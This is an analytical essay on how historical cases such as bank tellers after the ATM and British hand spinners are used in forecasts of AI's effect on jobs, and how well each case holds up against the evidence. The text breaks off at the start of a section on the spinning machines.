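# The historical cases most often cited in AI labor forecasts, checked against the evidence

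## How historical cases are used in AI labor forecasts, and how to test them

Economists, central bankers and company heads who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment often argue from history. They describe what happened to workers in a particular occupation after a labor-saving machine was introduced, and expect AI to have a similar effect. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a feature from November 2026, traces the worry behind these forecasts to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine for fear that it would make beggars of her subjects. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the feared outcome technological unemployment, which here means lasting unemployment or underemployment caused by labor-saving technology. Displacement is a broader term for people losing work because a machine takes over their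 tasks, whether or not total employment falls.

AI labor forecasts draw on a small set of historical cases: bank tellers after the cash machine, the hand spinners and handloom weavers of industrializing Britain, horses and farm workers after the tractor, telephone operators, bootmakers, elevator operators, typists and bookkeepers after the personal computer, and most recently radiologists.

### Why forecasters turn to the past

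Forecasters most want to predict the effects of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable human work and has effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger, but no country has labor statistics from an economy with such AI. Statistics on the AI of the past few years cover a short period, and their results conflict. *AI and jobs* by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), a review written partly at the International Labour Organization, reported that US companies adopting AI had cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 percent, while in Denmark the economic effects came to less than 1 percent. The reviewers also knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations, so forecasters can count the jobs at risk but not the jobs that might replace them.

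Some economists look to earlier disruptions of the labor market, from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, hoping these will help society prepare for AI. Casselman (2026) described this in *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho*, a New York Times report of October 2026 that the Brazilian site InfoMoney carried in Portuguese.

In *The Past and Future of Work*, the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) give a better reason for using historical cases than the lack of alternatives: the full effect of a machine on workers and their children takes decades to appear. The effects of recent technologies are still unfolding and are hard to separate from those of trade and offshoring. Schneider and Vipond also wrote that an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical tools could not have predicted the following century, because the data contained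 no change that was large enough. They think the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent on the right scale.

They may be right, but if only one past event is large enough, the forecaster has a sample of one, which is too small to give a base rate (how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases). Schneider and Vipond also complained that popular books on automation give economic history a brief and nearly always superficial chapter, and that simplified versions of the British story make the record look better than it was.

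### From a case to a forecast

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, used historical cases to forecast AI's effect on jobs in a radio interview in December 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025), he discussed Elizabethan knitting machines and then the Industrial Revolution, observed that "it didn’t cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs", and said his guess was that AI would most likely do something similar. That inference depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier technologies. Bailey was even more cautious in a speech in Sheffield, in which he found "no single story" in the history of technology and growth, according to Central Banking's *AI will transform growth and employment structure*.

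The White House Council of Economic Advisers cites several cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It starts with the Jevons paradox, which William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865, that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they may use more of it in total. The council gives irrigation water, electric lighting and road space as further examples, along with radiologists, whose employment is historically high although forecasters once expected AI to replace them. Its long-run example is farming, which employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015, while many new professions emerged. The council concludes that past disruptive technologies ultimately led to greater employment and earnings. AI could be the exception if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity dramatically without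 creating new demand for labor.

That passage combines two different arguments. In the coal example, people used more of the same resource. The farming example is nearly the opposite. Farm work became far more productive and farming's share of employment nearly vanished, so whatever kept Americans in work happened elsewhere in the economy. Radiologists are also the only workers on the Jevons list, which includes coal, water, light and roads. The council's analysis largely excludes AI that could perform all human tasks, so its reassurance does not extend to transformative AI, though a quick reader might think it does.

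Other writers reach a reassuring conclusion more quickly. In *Il valore del lavoro umano*, an essay published in Italian, Gilman (2026) lists the water frame that replaced the spinning jenny, the car that replaced the horse and the spreadsheet that replaced the bookkeeper. He notes that the economy never sank into idleness and concludes that AI will probably be less catastrophic than doomsayers claim. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) offers history as a guide to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* and argues that technology makes lives better.

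The alarming forecasts use the same method and sometimes the same event. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in warning that AI could put whole sectors out of work, just as the power loom ruined handloom weavers during the British Industrial Revolution. This is compatible with Bailey's statement, because he was looking at unemployment across a country over a long period, while Acemoglu and Johnson were looking at the earnings of one trade over a few years.

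The historian Adam Tooze suspects that people who turn to history when they are uncertain tend to arrive at a story with a tacitly comforting ending (*Against historic normalization*, 2026). His examples come from geopolitics. The cases cited in AI labor forecasts are less comforting than his theory would predict, since they include the weavers and the horses, but Gilman's essay and the council's paper fit his description well.

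### The arithmetic behind the cases

Even people who expect heavy job losses have used the Jevons argument. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that he invoked the argument in May 2026 but immediately added that AI is moving faster than past technologies. Whether the paradox applies to labor as well as coal depends partly on arithmetic.

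Employment in a line of work, measured in hours, equals output times labor per unit, the hours needed to make one unit. The number of workers changes in the same proportion if each works the same hours as before. A machine lowers labor per unit, and employment then rises or falls depending on how much more people buy.

Suppose labor per unit falls by a small share g. If labor makes up a share s of the cost of the product and the other costs stay put, the cost of a unit falls by s × g. If producers pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls by s × g as well. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent, so output grows by e × s × g. Subtracting the fall in labor per unit gives

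change in employment ≈ (e × s − 1) × g

If labor is half the cost of a product (s = 0.5), demand elasticity is 1.5, and labor per unit falls by 10 percent, then the price drops by 5 percent, buyers take 7.5 percent more, and employment falls by about 2.5 percent. Multiplying output by labor per unit (1.075 × 0.90 = 0.9675) gives a fall of 3.25 percent. The formula works for small changes but is misleading for large ones because it ignores the product of the change in output and the change in labor per unit.

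Employment grows only if e is larger than 1/s. Elastic demand (e above 1), which is how people often state the Jevons condition, is enough only when labor is the entire cost. The threshold is 2 when labor is half the cost and 5 when it is a fifth. The product in the example has elastic demand but still loses jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers correctly states that, for employment to grow, AI must raise productivity, the savings must reach prices, and demand must grow faster than labor per unit falls.

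It also follows that g determines the size of the change but not its direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gains from AI at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces, which means that labor per unit falls by roughly 13 to 23 percent on those tasks. Predicting from these figures whether employment will rise or fall also requires knowing how demand responds.

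The formula leaves out population growth and rising incomes, which can increase employment in an occupation even without automation. It also treats the machine as free, though its cost offsets part of the saving. It takes g as given, but firms choose how far to replace people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. The values of s and e can also change. As machines take over more of the work, labor's share of cost tends to shrink, which raises the threshold 1/s, and buyers who already own plenty of a product may stop responding to lower prices. An industry can therefore add workers for decades and then shed them without any change in the kind of technology.

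The formula also omits new products and new work, which may matter most over long periods. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, describes what Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, in which technologies create new tasks that people do better than machines. This produces new occupations, such as engineers, telephone operators and software designers. Finally, the formula omits wages, which can collapse even in an occupation that keeps all its workers.

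### Tasks and jobs

The g in the formula refers to a whole job, but most machines take over only some of the tasks, or activities, within it. In an example from Chicago Booth Review, reading a scan is one task within the job of radiology. If a task fills 40 percent of a worker's hours and a machine halves the time it takes, the job's labor per unit falls by 20 percent.

Forecasts go wrong when they infer job losses directly from what machines can do. In Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, the economist David Deming cites as an example a well-known Oxford estimate from 2013 that put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Eleven years later, he notes, the United States had 22 million more jobs. This is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks, because total employment tends to grow with population and can rise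 even while particular occupations lose many jobs. But the estimate did rest on experts' judgments of which tasks machines could do, and such judgments leave out whether anyone will adopt the machine and what workers will do with the time it saves.

Amodei's second argument in the exchange Fortune reported bears on those hours. It uses Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. If AI does most of a job very fast, the part left to people becomes the bottleneck, and the people who can do it remain necessary. This protects them only as long as some necessary task is still left to people.

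### Questions to put to a case

The first step in testing a historical case is to establish what it claims. "Bank tellers survived the cash machine" might mean that the number of tellers rose after the machine was introduced, that it rose because of the machine, or that tellers' jobs are safe from the next machine. Evidence that the number rose does little to support the other two claims.

The next step is to check the data series behind each figure. The council puts farming at 43 percent of employment in 1860. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) gives 41 percent of the workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. The two sources probably count farm workers differently, since otherwise farming's share would have hardly moved in the forty years before 1900. Both figures are also shares, which can fall while the number of farm workers rises.

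The choice of window, meaning the start and end years over which a case is judged, can determine the conclusion by itself. Deming's essay is an example. American factories had electrified about half of their mechanical drive by the early 1920s, which was 90 years after Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic generation and 40 years after Edison's light bulb. Deming dates the breakthrough in generative AI to between 2014 and 2017, applies the shorter interval and expects about four more decades of adoption. Counting from Faraday would put the end of the process half a century later. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, which makes electricity's timetable look like a poor guide on either count. This does not settle the matter, because first using a tool is different from rebuilding work around it. Zeytoon-Nejad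 (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, instead uses electricity as a sign that the gains from AI will appear in every industry, a claim that depends less on the timetable.

The choice of period matters more for the Industrial Revolution. Kishtainy observes that waves of technology did not produce ever-rising unemployment over two centuries. In the early decades, though, real wages stagnated while output per worker rose. Wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century, too late to benefit a weaver working in 1820.

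Headcount, the number of people employed in an occupation, is the easiest outcome to find and the one most stories use. It doesn't measure wages or what happened to incumbents, the workers who held the job when the machine arrived. An occupation can keep a steady headcount while younger or cheaper workers replace every incumbent. Researchers can learn what happened to incumbents only by following the same people over time. An economist quoted in Davidson College's *Can the Industrial Revolution Prepare Us for the AI Era?* (2025) did this for American workers in routine manual jobs, tracing them 10 or 20 years later. Headcount also would not show that, in aggregate, Black workers lagged a generation behind in times of disruption.

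Other changes in the same years also matter. Chicago Booth Review attributes the demand for radiologists partly to an aging population, which would have produced more scans with or without AI. In other cases, the outside factors include wars, new regulations and foreign competition, and anyone who leaves them out mistakes their effects for those of the technology.

The remedy, where one exists, is a comparison group. A trend records what happened after a machine arrived, while a causal estimate compares that with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers look at similar places or workers that the machine had not yet reached. Suppose an occupation grows from 100 workers to 110 in towns that adopt a machine, and from 100 to 130 in similar towns that do not. Employment in the adopting towns rose by 10, but the machine's estimated effect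 is a loss of 20. Someone with accurate figures from only the adopting towns would wrongly conclude that the workers thrived alongside the machine.

Comparing towns that adopted a machine with towns that did not works only if both groups were on similar paths beforehand and the machine did not affect the comparison towns indirectly. If the adopting towns sell cheaper goods everywhere and take customers from the other towns, those towns shrink, which biases the estimate. When a technology reaches the whole economy at once, there is no unaffected group to use as a comparison. The best causal estimates therefore tend to come from narrow cases, such as a single occupation in one country, which are also the least like transformative AI.

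## Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers serve customers at the counter of a branch, taking deposits, cashing checks and paying out money. The automated teller machine (ATM), or cash machine, took over the most common of these tasks. Chemical Bank installed the first one in the United States at a Long Island branch in 1969, and by 2015 the country had about 400,000, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post by the economist Timothy Taylor on the blog Conversable Economist. The number of tellers held steady or rose slightly until about 2010, though Taylor wrote that he would have guessed it fell as the machines spread. This surprising result has made tellers a favorite example among people who expect AI to spare jobs.

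### The story and the people who use it

The usual version comes from *Toil and Technology* (2015), by James Bessen of Boston University. Bessen wrote that ATMs cut the number of tellers a branch in the average urban market needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches therefore cost less to run, and banks competing for market share opened more of them, raising the number in urban areas by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small-business owners, to whom they could sell the bank's more profitable products. Bessen used the example to answer the 2013 Oxford estimate of jobs at high risk of automation.

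The MIT economist David Autor retold the story a few months later in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), adding national totals of 500,000 US tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010. He also warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic", and that a teller who could count money but couldn't sell would probably do badly in a modern bank. Bessen has been careful too. Quality Digest quotes him as arguing only that automation "can and often does" increase jobs.

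People who apply the story to AI often leave out these warnings. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, US Vice President J. D. Vance (2025) used it to argue that fears of AI replacing workers are overstated. He said that the ATM made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in finance than when the machine was created, for better pay. In an interview quoted in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he called the bank teller "the example I always give". At an event in North Dakota, he said that more people work as bank tellers, according to an automated transcript on PolitiQuote's *If you go back to the 1970s when the automatic teller…*. That claim goes further than the one about customer service, which could include call center staff.

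Two more versions appeared in August 2026. In *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* (2026), Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, repeated Bessen's figures to reassure readers about AI. In *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), Adam Schickling, chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, made the more elaborate argument that AI is still in its "ATM phase", in which a machine automates particular tasks and leaves the broader structure of work largely intact.

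Barack Obama used the cash machine to make the opposite point in June 2011, when unemployment was 9.1 percent. He told NBC that businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers, and gave the example of customers who use an ATM instead of a teller. The Washington Examiner's *Obama* (2011) called this an odd explanation of the poor economy. He was wrong about tellers, judging by the totals up to 2010. Their numbers were just starting to fall when he spoke, though the cash machine was probably not the main reason.

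### The branch arithmetic

Bessen's figures do not add up to an increase. Take an urban market with 100 branches in 1988. At 20 tellers each, it employs 2,000. By 2004 it has 143 branches with 13 tellers each, or 1,859 in all. Tellers per branch have fallen to 0.65 of their old level, branches have risen to 1.43 times theirs, and 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93. Urban teller employment has dropped by about 7 percent. To break even, banks would have had to open about 54 percent more branches. (This is the earlier formula of output times labor per unit, with the branch as the unit of output.)

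Even allowing for rounding, the figures imply a decline. If the true figures were 19.5 and 13.5, the most favorable values that still round to 20 and 13, employment would fall by 1 percent. An average over markets can differ from a national total, since a few large cities may have grown faster than the rest, and the figures leave out rural branches. But "20 to 13" and "43 percent", which Moore quotes to explain why the number of tellers rose, together describe a small decline. Bessen wrote that teller jobs did not disappear, which is compatible with losing 7 percent of them.

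One set of national figures supports the story better. *Banking sector* (2004), a blog post, quotes a Fortune article by Ellen Florian, who reported that there were 58,000 branches and 484,000 tellers in 1985, and close to 75,000 branches and 539,000 tellers at the time of writing. The number of branches had grown by 29 percent and the number of tellers by 11 percent, so tellers per branch had fallen by only 14 percent, from 8.3 to 7.2.

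These numbers are hard to reconcile with Bessen's. If urban branches had 20 tellers each in the late 1980s and the national average was about 8, then no more than about 42 percent of branches could have been urban, even if all the others had no tellers. The two sources may define a branch differently, or Bessen's average may give a lot of weight to markets with unusually large branches. The machine could have directly cut the number of tellers per branch by about a third or by about a seventh, though most retellings treat this effect as well established.

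### When the jobs were added

If cash machines created teller jobs, teller employment should have grown fastest while the machines were spreading. In 1970, the United States had almost no cash machines and, by the count usually quoted, about 300,000 tellers. That count is rough, but the pattern would hold even if it were off by a fair amount. The economics blog econlife gives counts of both tellers and machines for 1985 and 2002. The table shows these counts alongside total US employment from the government's household survey.

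| Year | Tellers | Cash machines | Total US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 300,000 | almost none | 79 million |
| 1985 | 484,000 to 500,000 | 60,000 | 107 million |
| 2002 | 527,000 | 352,000 | 136 million |

The lower teller figure for 1985 comes from Florian and the higher one from econlife. By either figure, more than four fifths of the growth in teller numbers between 1970 and 2002 had happened by 1985. Over the next 17 years, banks and other operators added nearly 300,000 cash machines, and the number of tellers rose by between 5 and 9 percent.

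Total employment grew by about 36 percent in the first period and 27 percent in the second, so teller employment went from outgrowing the labor market to falling well behind it. Autor noted a similar lag in his own totals. Between 1980 and 2010, the number of tellers rose by 10 percent while US employment rose by about 40 percent. Tellers would have had to reach roughly 700,000 to keep their share of employment.

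One objection is that dating the arrival of ATMs by the number installed puts it too late. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, counted transactions instead. Americans made fewer than 10 million ATM transactions in 1975, 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995. With 60,000 machines in 1985, that is about 160 transactions per machine per day, so customers were already using them heavily. Some of the early growth in teller jobs therefore overlapped with real automation, and 1970 to 1985 was not strictly a pre-ATM period. Even so, growth in teller jobs slowed sharply as the machines multiplied. That doesn't prove the machines slowed it, but it counts against the view that they sped it up.

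### Bank workers in the 1990s

Ben Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, was writing when the usual view of bank jobs was much gloomier. Banking employment had grown steadily since the Second World War, even through the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, and economics textbooks sometimes used tellers as an example of a secure job with poor prospects for a raise. Banking employment peaked at 1.5 million in 1989. By 1996 it had fallen by more than 6 percent, although national employment grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1992. Some analysts expected it to fall another 20 percent by the end of the following decade.

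Craig concluded that the job losses came from equipment replacing workers, after ruling out other causes. Demand for banking had not fallen, since bank assets grew by 15 percent in real terms between 1988 and 1995. Mergers cut the number of banks by more than 20 percent over the same years, but an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2 percent when he held bank size, loan mix and other factors constant. Morisi (1996) had examined the same losses for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* and blamed both technology and mergers.

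Craig may have overlooked other causes, and the technology he considered included much more than the cash machine. Scanners recorded checks that clerks had once logged by hand, bookkeeping programs let one person do the work of several, and banks were replacing the judgment of experienced loan officers with formulas. Despite his paper's title, Craig measured all bank jobs, not just tellers' jobs, so the 6 percent fall he found doesn't contradict the slow rise in the number of tellers. The number of tellers may also have fallen in the early 1990s and recovered later, which a comparison of 1985 with 2002 would not show.

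Craig's most useful contribution was to show where bank workers went. Every March, the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey asks people about their work in the previous year. Craig took 11,560 respondents from 1988 to 1996 whose longest job in the previous year had been in banking and looked at what they were doing at the time of the survey. About 78 percent were still in banking, 13.5 percent had jobs in other industries, 2.2 percent were unemployed and 6.1 percent had left the labor force.

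More than a fifth of bank workers left the industry in a typical year, while the industry was shrinking by roughly 1 percent a year. With that much turnover, a bank can cut many positions without firing many people by hiring fewer replacements. A small group of workers was hit hard. By the numbers in Craig's table, about a tenth of those who left banking were unemployed (his text gives a sixth), and more than half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. Most of them were still looking for a job in banking.

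The survey is the closest thing in this case to evidence about incumbent tellers, but it falls short. It groups tellers with executives and programmers, doesn't record what people earned in their next job, and can't distinguish a teller who retired happily from one who gave up looking for work. Schickling writes that the ATM posed far less of a threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s than many forecasts suggested. He may be right, but his evidence is that total teller employment stayed broadly stable, which doesn't show what happened to the people already in the job. The work was also shifting toward sales, where Autor expected some of the existing tellers to struggle.

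### Branching laws and the missing comparison

Bessen attributed the new branches to cheaper staffing and competition for market share. Taylor added that during the 1980s and 1990s many states relaxed laws limiting how many branches a bank could open, both within a state and across state lines. Autor also mentions this, in a parenthesis.

Banks had reasons to open branches that were unrelated to the cost of tellers. Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, trace steady growth in US commercial bank branches back to 1929, forty years before the first American cash machine. Growth accelerated in the 1990s after Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which lifted restrictions on branching between states. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, likewise describe deregulation as the main driver of the restructuring before the financial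 crisis, when large banks were expanding their physical reach through new branches and acquisitions.

Moore says instead that banks responded to the ATM by pressing for looser laws. If so, some of the growth that followed deregulation would be due to the ATM, but he offers no evidence for his claim.

In Bessen's urban figures, the ATM's estimated effect on teller jobs depends on how many of the new branches it caused. His account assumes that the machines caused the whole fall from 20 tellers per branch to 13. If they also caused all the new branches, their net effect was the 7 percent loss worked out above. If deregulation would have produced the same branches anyway, an urban market without ATMs would have gone from 2,000 tellers to 2,860, and the machines reduced that to 1,859, a loss of 35 percent. The true figure could be anywhere between, and the headcount can't narrow the range. In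 both cases the machines reduced employment. To get an increase from these figures, one has to assume that something other than the ATM caused part of the fall in tellers per branch, which weakens the claim that the machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed.

Bessen, Autor and Craig offer a trend and a plausible mechanism, but no causal estimate of the cash machine's effect on tellers. A study could estimate that effect by comparing similar cities, under the same branching laws, where banks installed machines early and late. States loosened those laws at different dates, so such a study is probably feasible. Until someone points to one, it is fair to say that tellers survived the cash machine from 1980 to 2010, but the claim that the machine created teller jobs is a guess.

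### After 2010

Teller employment then fell steeply. By the writer David Oks's count, the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of 51 percent. Oks argued in March 2026 that the smartphone caused this decline, whereas the cash machine had not reduced teller employment. In his view, the cash machine took over some of the teller's tasks but left banking centered on the branch, while the smartphone replaced branch banking altogether. Customers who bank by phone don't need a teller, however good the teller is at tasks no machine can do.

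Schickling accepts this part of the history. He writes that mobile banking automated the entire trip to the bank. In 2007, about 36 percent of customers said branches were their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9 percent did. He adds that a 2000 law also mattered because it gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink ones. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* mentions another law, the Check 21 Act of 2003, which helped people deposit checks from their phones.

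The timing fits Oks's argument, but it also fits other explanations. The financial crisis of 2008 left many banks with bad loans and set off mergers, and the very low interest rates that followed reduced what banks could earn on deposits. Two studies of branch closures help distinguish between these explanations, although neither counts tellers.

Keil and Ongena examined US bank branches from 1994 to 2020. The number of branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and had fallen by 12 percent by 2020. In an average year, about 3.3 percent of branches closed. Keil and Ongena measured technology by counting how often each bank used technology-related words in its annual reports to the US securities regulator. They then compared this measure with the bank's share of bad loans and its involvement in mergers as predictors of which branches would close.

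A branch was 29 percent more likely to close at a bank that often wrote about technology (the 90th percentile) than at one that seldom did (the 10th). The same comparison for bad loans showed a 30 percent higher chance of closing. Of the two, only the bad-loan result remained once Keil and Ongena controlled for county, bank and year together. When two banks with overlapping branch networks merged, a branch's chance of closing roughly tripled.

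Of Keil and Ongena's results, the one that least fits Oks's argument came from splitting the technology words into two groups. Words about banks' internal systems, such as "algorithm" and "cloud computing", were somewhat associated with branch closures. Words about customer services, such as "online banking", were not, and if anything were associated with branch openings. Keil and Ongena concluded that their data do not support the popular explanation, though they also say they cannot establish cause and effect.

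There are two good reasons not to take this as a refutation. First, a bank's annual report is a poor measure of how its customers use their phones. Most large banks offered an app by the 2010s, so differences in how much they wrote about it may mean little. Second, the strictest version of the analysis controls for the year, which removes the effect of anything that hit all banks at the same time, such as the nationwide release of a phone.

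Narayanan and colleagues looked at customers instead. They used data on branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 and compared branches of the same bank in the same year but in different neighborhoods. All of a bank's customers get the same app, so differences in app quality don't affect the comparison. For each branch, they estimated how much the bank gained from depositors who accept less than the market rate of interest. The gain is smaller where residents are well educated and own stocks. Such people are more likely to bank digitally and to move their money when another bank pays more.

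Large banks closed about 4 percent of their branches in an average year. Where the estimated gain was one standard deviation higher, the closure rate was about 0.4 percentage points lower, a tenth of the average. After the pandemic, the effect grew to more than one percentage point, or about a quarter of the closure rate. Local growth in lending explained very little. Mobile phone location data also showed that visits fell by 31 percent at large banks' branches and 15 percent at small banks' branches between 2019 and 2021. The falls were steeper in neighborhoods with more financially sophisticated residents.

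This is better evidence for Oks than the timing is, and the design is stronger than Keil and Ongena's for this purpose. But it still relies on education, age and stock ownership as stand-ins for digital banking. People with those characteristics differ in other ways too, and many of them were working from home after 2020. The study explains why a bank closed one branch and kept another. Narayanan and colleagues infer from this pattern that technology caused the national reversal around 2010, but their method can't test that directly.

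Evidence from other countries gives mixed support to the idea that smartphones caused branch closures. Narayanan and colleagues report that phone-based payments spread faster in many places than in the United States, that branches per person have fallen twice as fast in the European Union, and that the Netherlands has lost 85 percent of its branches. But Keil and Ongena point out that closures began much earlier in some other countries, which the smartphone alone can't explain. The decline was also very uneven within the United States. In Texas, where smartphones were presumably as common as elsewhere, 82 percent of counties had no decline in branches between 2009 and 2020, and 37 percent gained some.

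A larger gap remains between these studies and Oks's claim. Branches fell by 12 percent up to 2020, while his count of full-time tellers fell by 51 percent up to 2022. Closures sped up after 2020, so the periods don't match exactly, but branch closures can account for only a minority of the lost jobs. Most must have been lost at branches that stayed open. The smartphone could easily have caused those losses too, by reducing visits, and the fall in visits suggests that it did. Better cash machines may also have contributed. On its *Tellers* page, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers per branch to keep falling, partly because of "enhanced ATMs", which can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks that let one teller serve several locations. Moore's statement that the ATM did not cause the decline is therefore too confident, at least for the years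 to come.

### How many tellers are left

Sources differ on whether the United States has more tellers than it did before the cash machine because they count different things, and they seldom make this clear.

| Source | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor | 500,000 (1980) | about 550,000 (2010) | +10% |
| *Banking sector*, quoting Fortune | 484,000 (1985) | 539,000 (2004) | +11% |
| econlife | about 500,000 (1985) | 527,000 (2002) | +5% |
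| Brookings | at most 429,000 (2000) | 472,000 (2018) | over +10% |
| Oks, full-time tellers only | 332,000 (2010) | 164,000 (2022) | −51% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, projection | 339,200 (2025) | 294,500 (2035) | −13% |

Brookings gives only the 2018 figure and the growth since 2000, which together imply a 2000 figure about 100,000 lower than econlife's count for 2002. That gap is larger than the entire increase the story is supposed to explain. Hiring could not plausibly have risen enough in two years to account for it, so the two figures must come from different surveys or use different definitions.

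For 2010, Autor has about 550,000 tellers and Oks has 332,000, partly because Oks leaves out part-time workers. That may not explain the whole gap, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics says that most tellers work full time, and Oks's figure for 2022, 164,000, is less than half of the 339,200 jobs that the Bureau counted in 2025. A count of jobs reported by employers can also differ from a count of people who describe themselves as tellers. It would therefore be a mistake to combine these sources and conclude that teller numbers doubled between 2022 and 2025 (from Oks's 164,000 to the Bureau's 339,200) or fell by 70 percent between 2010 and 2022 (from Autor's 550,000 to Oks's 164,000). Still, the number of tellers clearly fell after 2010. If Brookings took its 472,000 for 2018 from the Bureau, as seems likely, teller jobs fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2025.

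Vance's statement that more people work as tellers now can be true if the Bureau's 339,200 is compared with the rough figure of 300,000 for 1970. Total US employment about doubled over that time. Teller jobs have fallen by about a third from Autor's figure of 500,000 for 1980, when hardly any of today's machines existed. The number of full-time tellers alone is well below any of the earlier counts. Vance's other version, about customer service in finance, may well be correct, but it doesn't concern the people whose work the machine took over.

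Vance and Moore both add that tellers earn more than they used to, but neither gives a figure. The Bureau put median pay for tellers at $43,030 in 2025, about 16 percent below the median for all occupations. Testing the claim would require a series of tellers' wages since the 1970s, adjusted for inflation and compared with other workers' pay.

The Bureau also expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year until 2035, all of them to replace people who retire or move to other work. Like banking in Craig's day, the occupation can shrink while hiring continues. The decline is much gentler for people already working as tellers than the headcount suggests, though the job is harder to find for young people who might once have taken it.

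### Which phase AI is in

Oks and Schickling agree about most of this history but use it differently. Both distinguish a machine that takes over tasks from one that changes how the whole service works. Schickling concludes that fears of widespread job loss from AI are likely overblown. He writes that nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, employment has not fallen widely in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that serious disruption would require companies to redesign their work around the technology.

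The distinction is more helpful than counting the tasks a machine can do, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. The cash machine also spared people the trip to the bank, and Moore notes that by the mid-1990s banks were installing machines in stores, stadiums and even churches. An observer at that time could reasonably have said that the ATM was replacing the branch, and would have been wrong for another fifteen years. Someone looking at AI today has the same difficulty. Some companies already give their staff AI assistants, which adds a tool to existing jobs, and others already let AI agents handle a customer's request from beginning to end, which removes the need for staff to serve that customer.

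Schickling's reassurance also depends on how long the first phase lasts. For tellers it lasted about four decades, from 1969 to around 2010, long enough for most of those working in 1969 to reach retirement. The case does not imply that the first phase will last as long with AI. The absence of large job losses after four years is consistent with either the early part of a slow transition or the period shortly before a fast one.

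The first phase of the ATM did little harm to tellers partly because banks were opening branches, which they were doing partly because legislators had just allowed it. Anyone who expects another occupation to fare as well with AI should be able to say what will raise demand for its work by at least half while AI cuts the labor needed for a given amount of work by a third.

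## Hand spinners in Britain, 1770 to 1834

Unlike American bank tellers, who kept their jobs for about four decades while cash machines spread, Britain's hand spinners lost their work to machines between about 1770 and the 1830s. Hand spinning was probably the country's largest occupation outside farming, and most of the new factory jobs went to other people in other places. Popular accounts of technology and work usually skip the spinners and start with the handloom weavers. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider studied the spinners in a *Past & Present* article (2026), which he summarizes in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*. He calls their case the largest example of technological unemployment yet examined.

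### Spinning at home

Spinning turns loose wool, cotton or flax into yarn for weaving. The spinner draws out a bundle of combed fibers, twists them and winds the thread onto a spindle. A spinning wheel sped up the twisting but still made only one thread at a time. According to the economic historian Burnette, a handloom weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners.

Nearly all spinners were women and children who worked at home. A merchant supplied the fiber and paid them by the amount they spun. They often stopped spinning during the harvest and spun most in winter, as Humphries and Schneider (2018) explain in *Stranded spinsters*. A spinner's husband or father usually worked in another trade, so spinning provided a second income for the family.

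Hand spinning took little capital to start. A pamphlet of about 1794, reprinted in Modern History Sourcebook's *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, put the cost of a wheel at two shillings and a reel at three. Children could spin from the age of five, and a wife and four children could together add six or seven shillings a week to a laborer's pay, or less than three pence a day each.

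Account books also show low earnings. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider used an Essex cloth maker's cashbook to trace a Widow Watson, who delivered 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759. That is about two pounds a week, whereas historians had often assumed that a woman could spin a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider concluded that spinners could barely support themselves, let alone a family.

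### What the machines did

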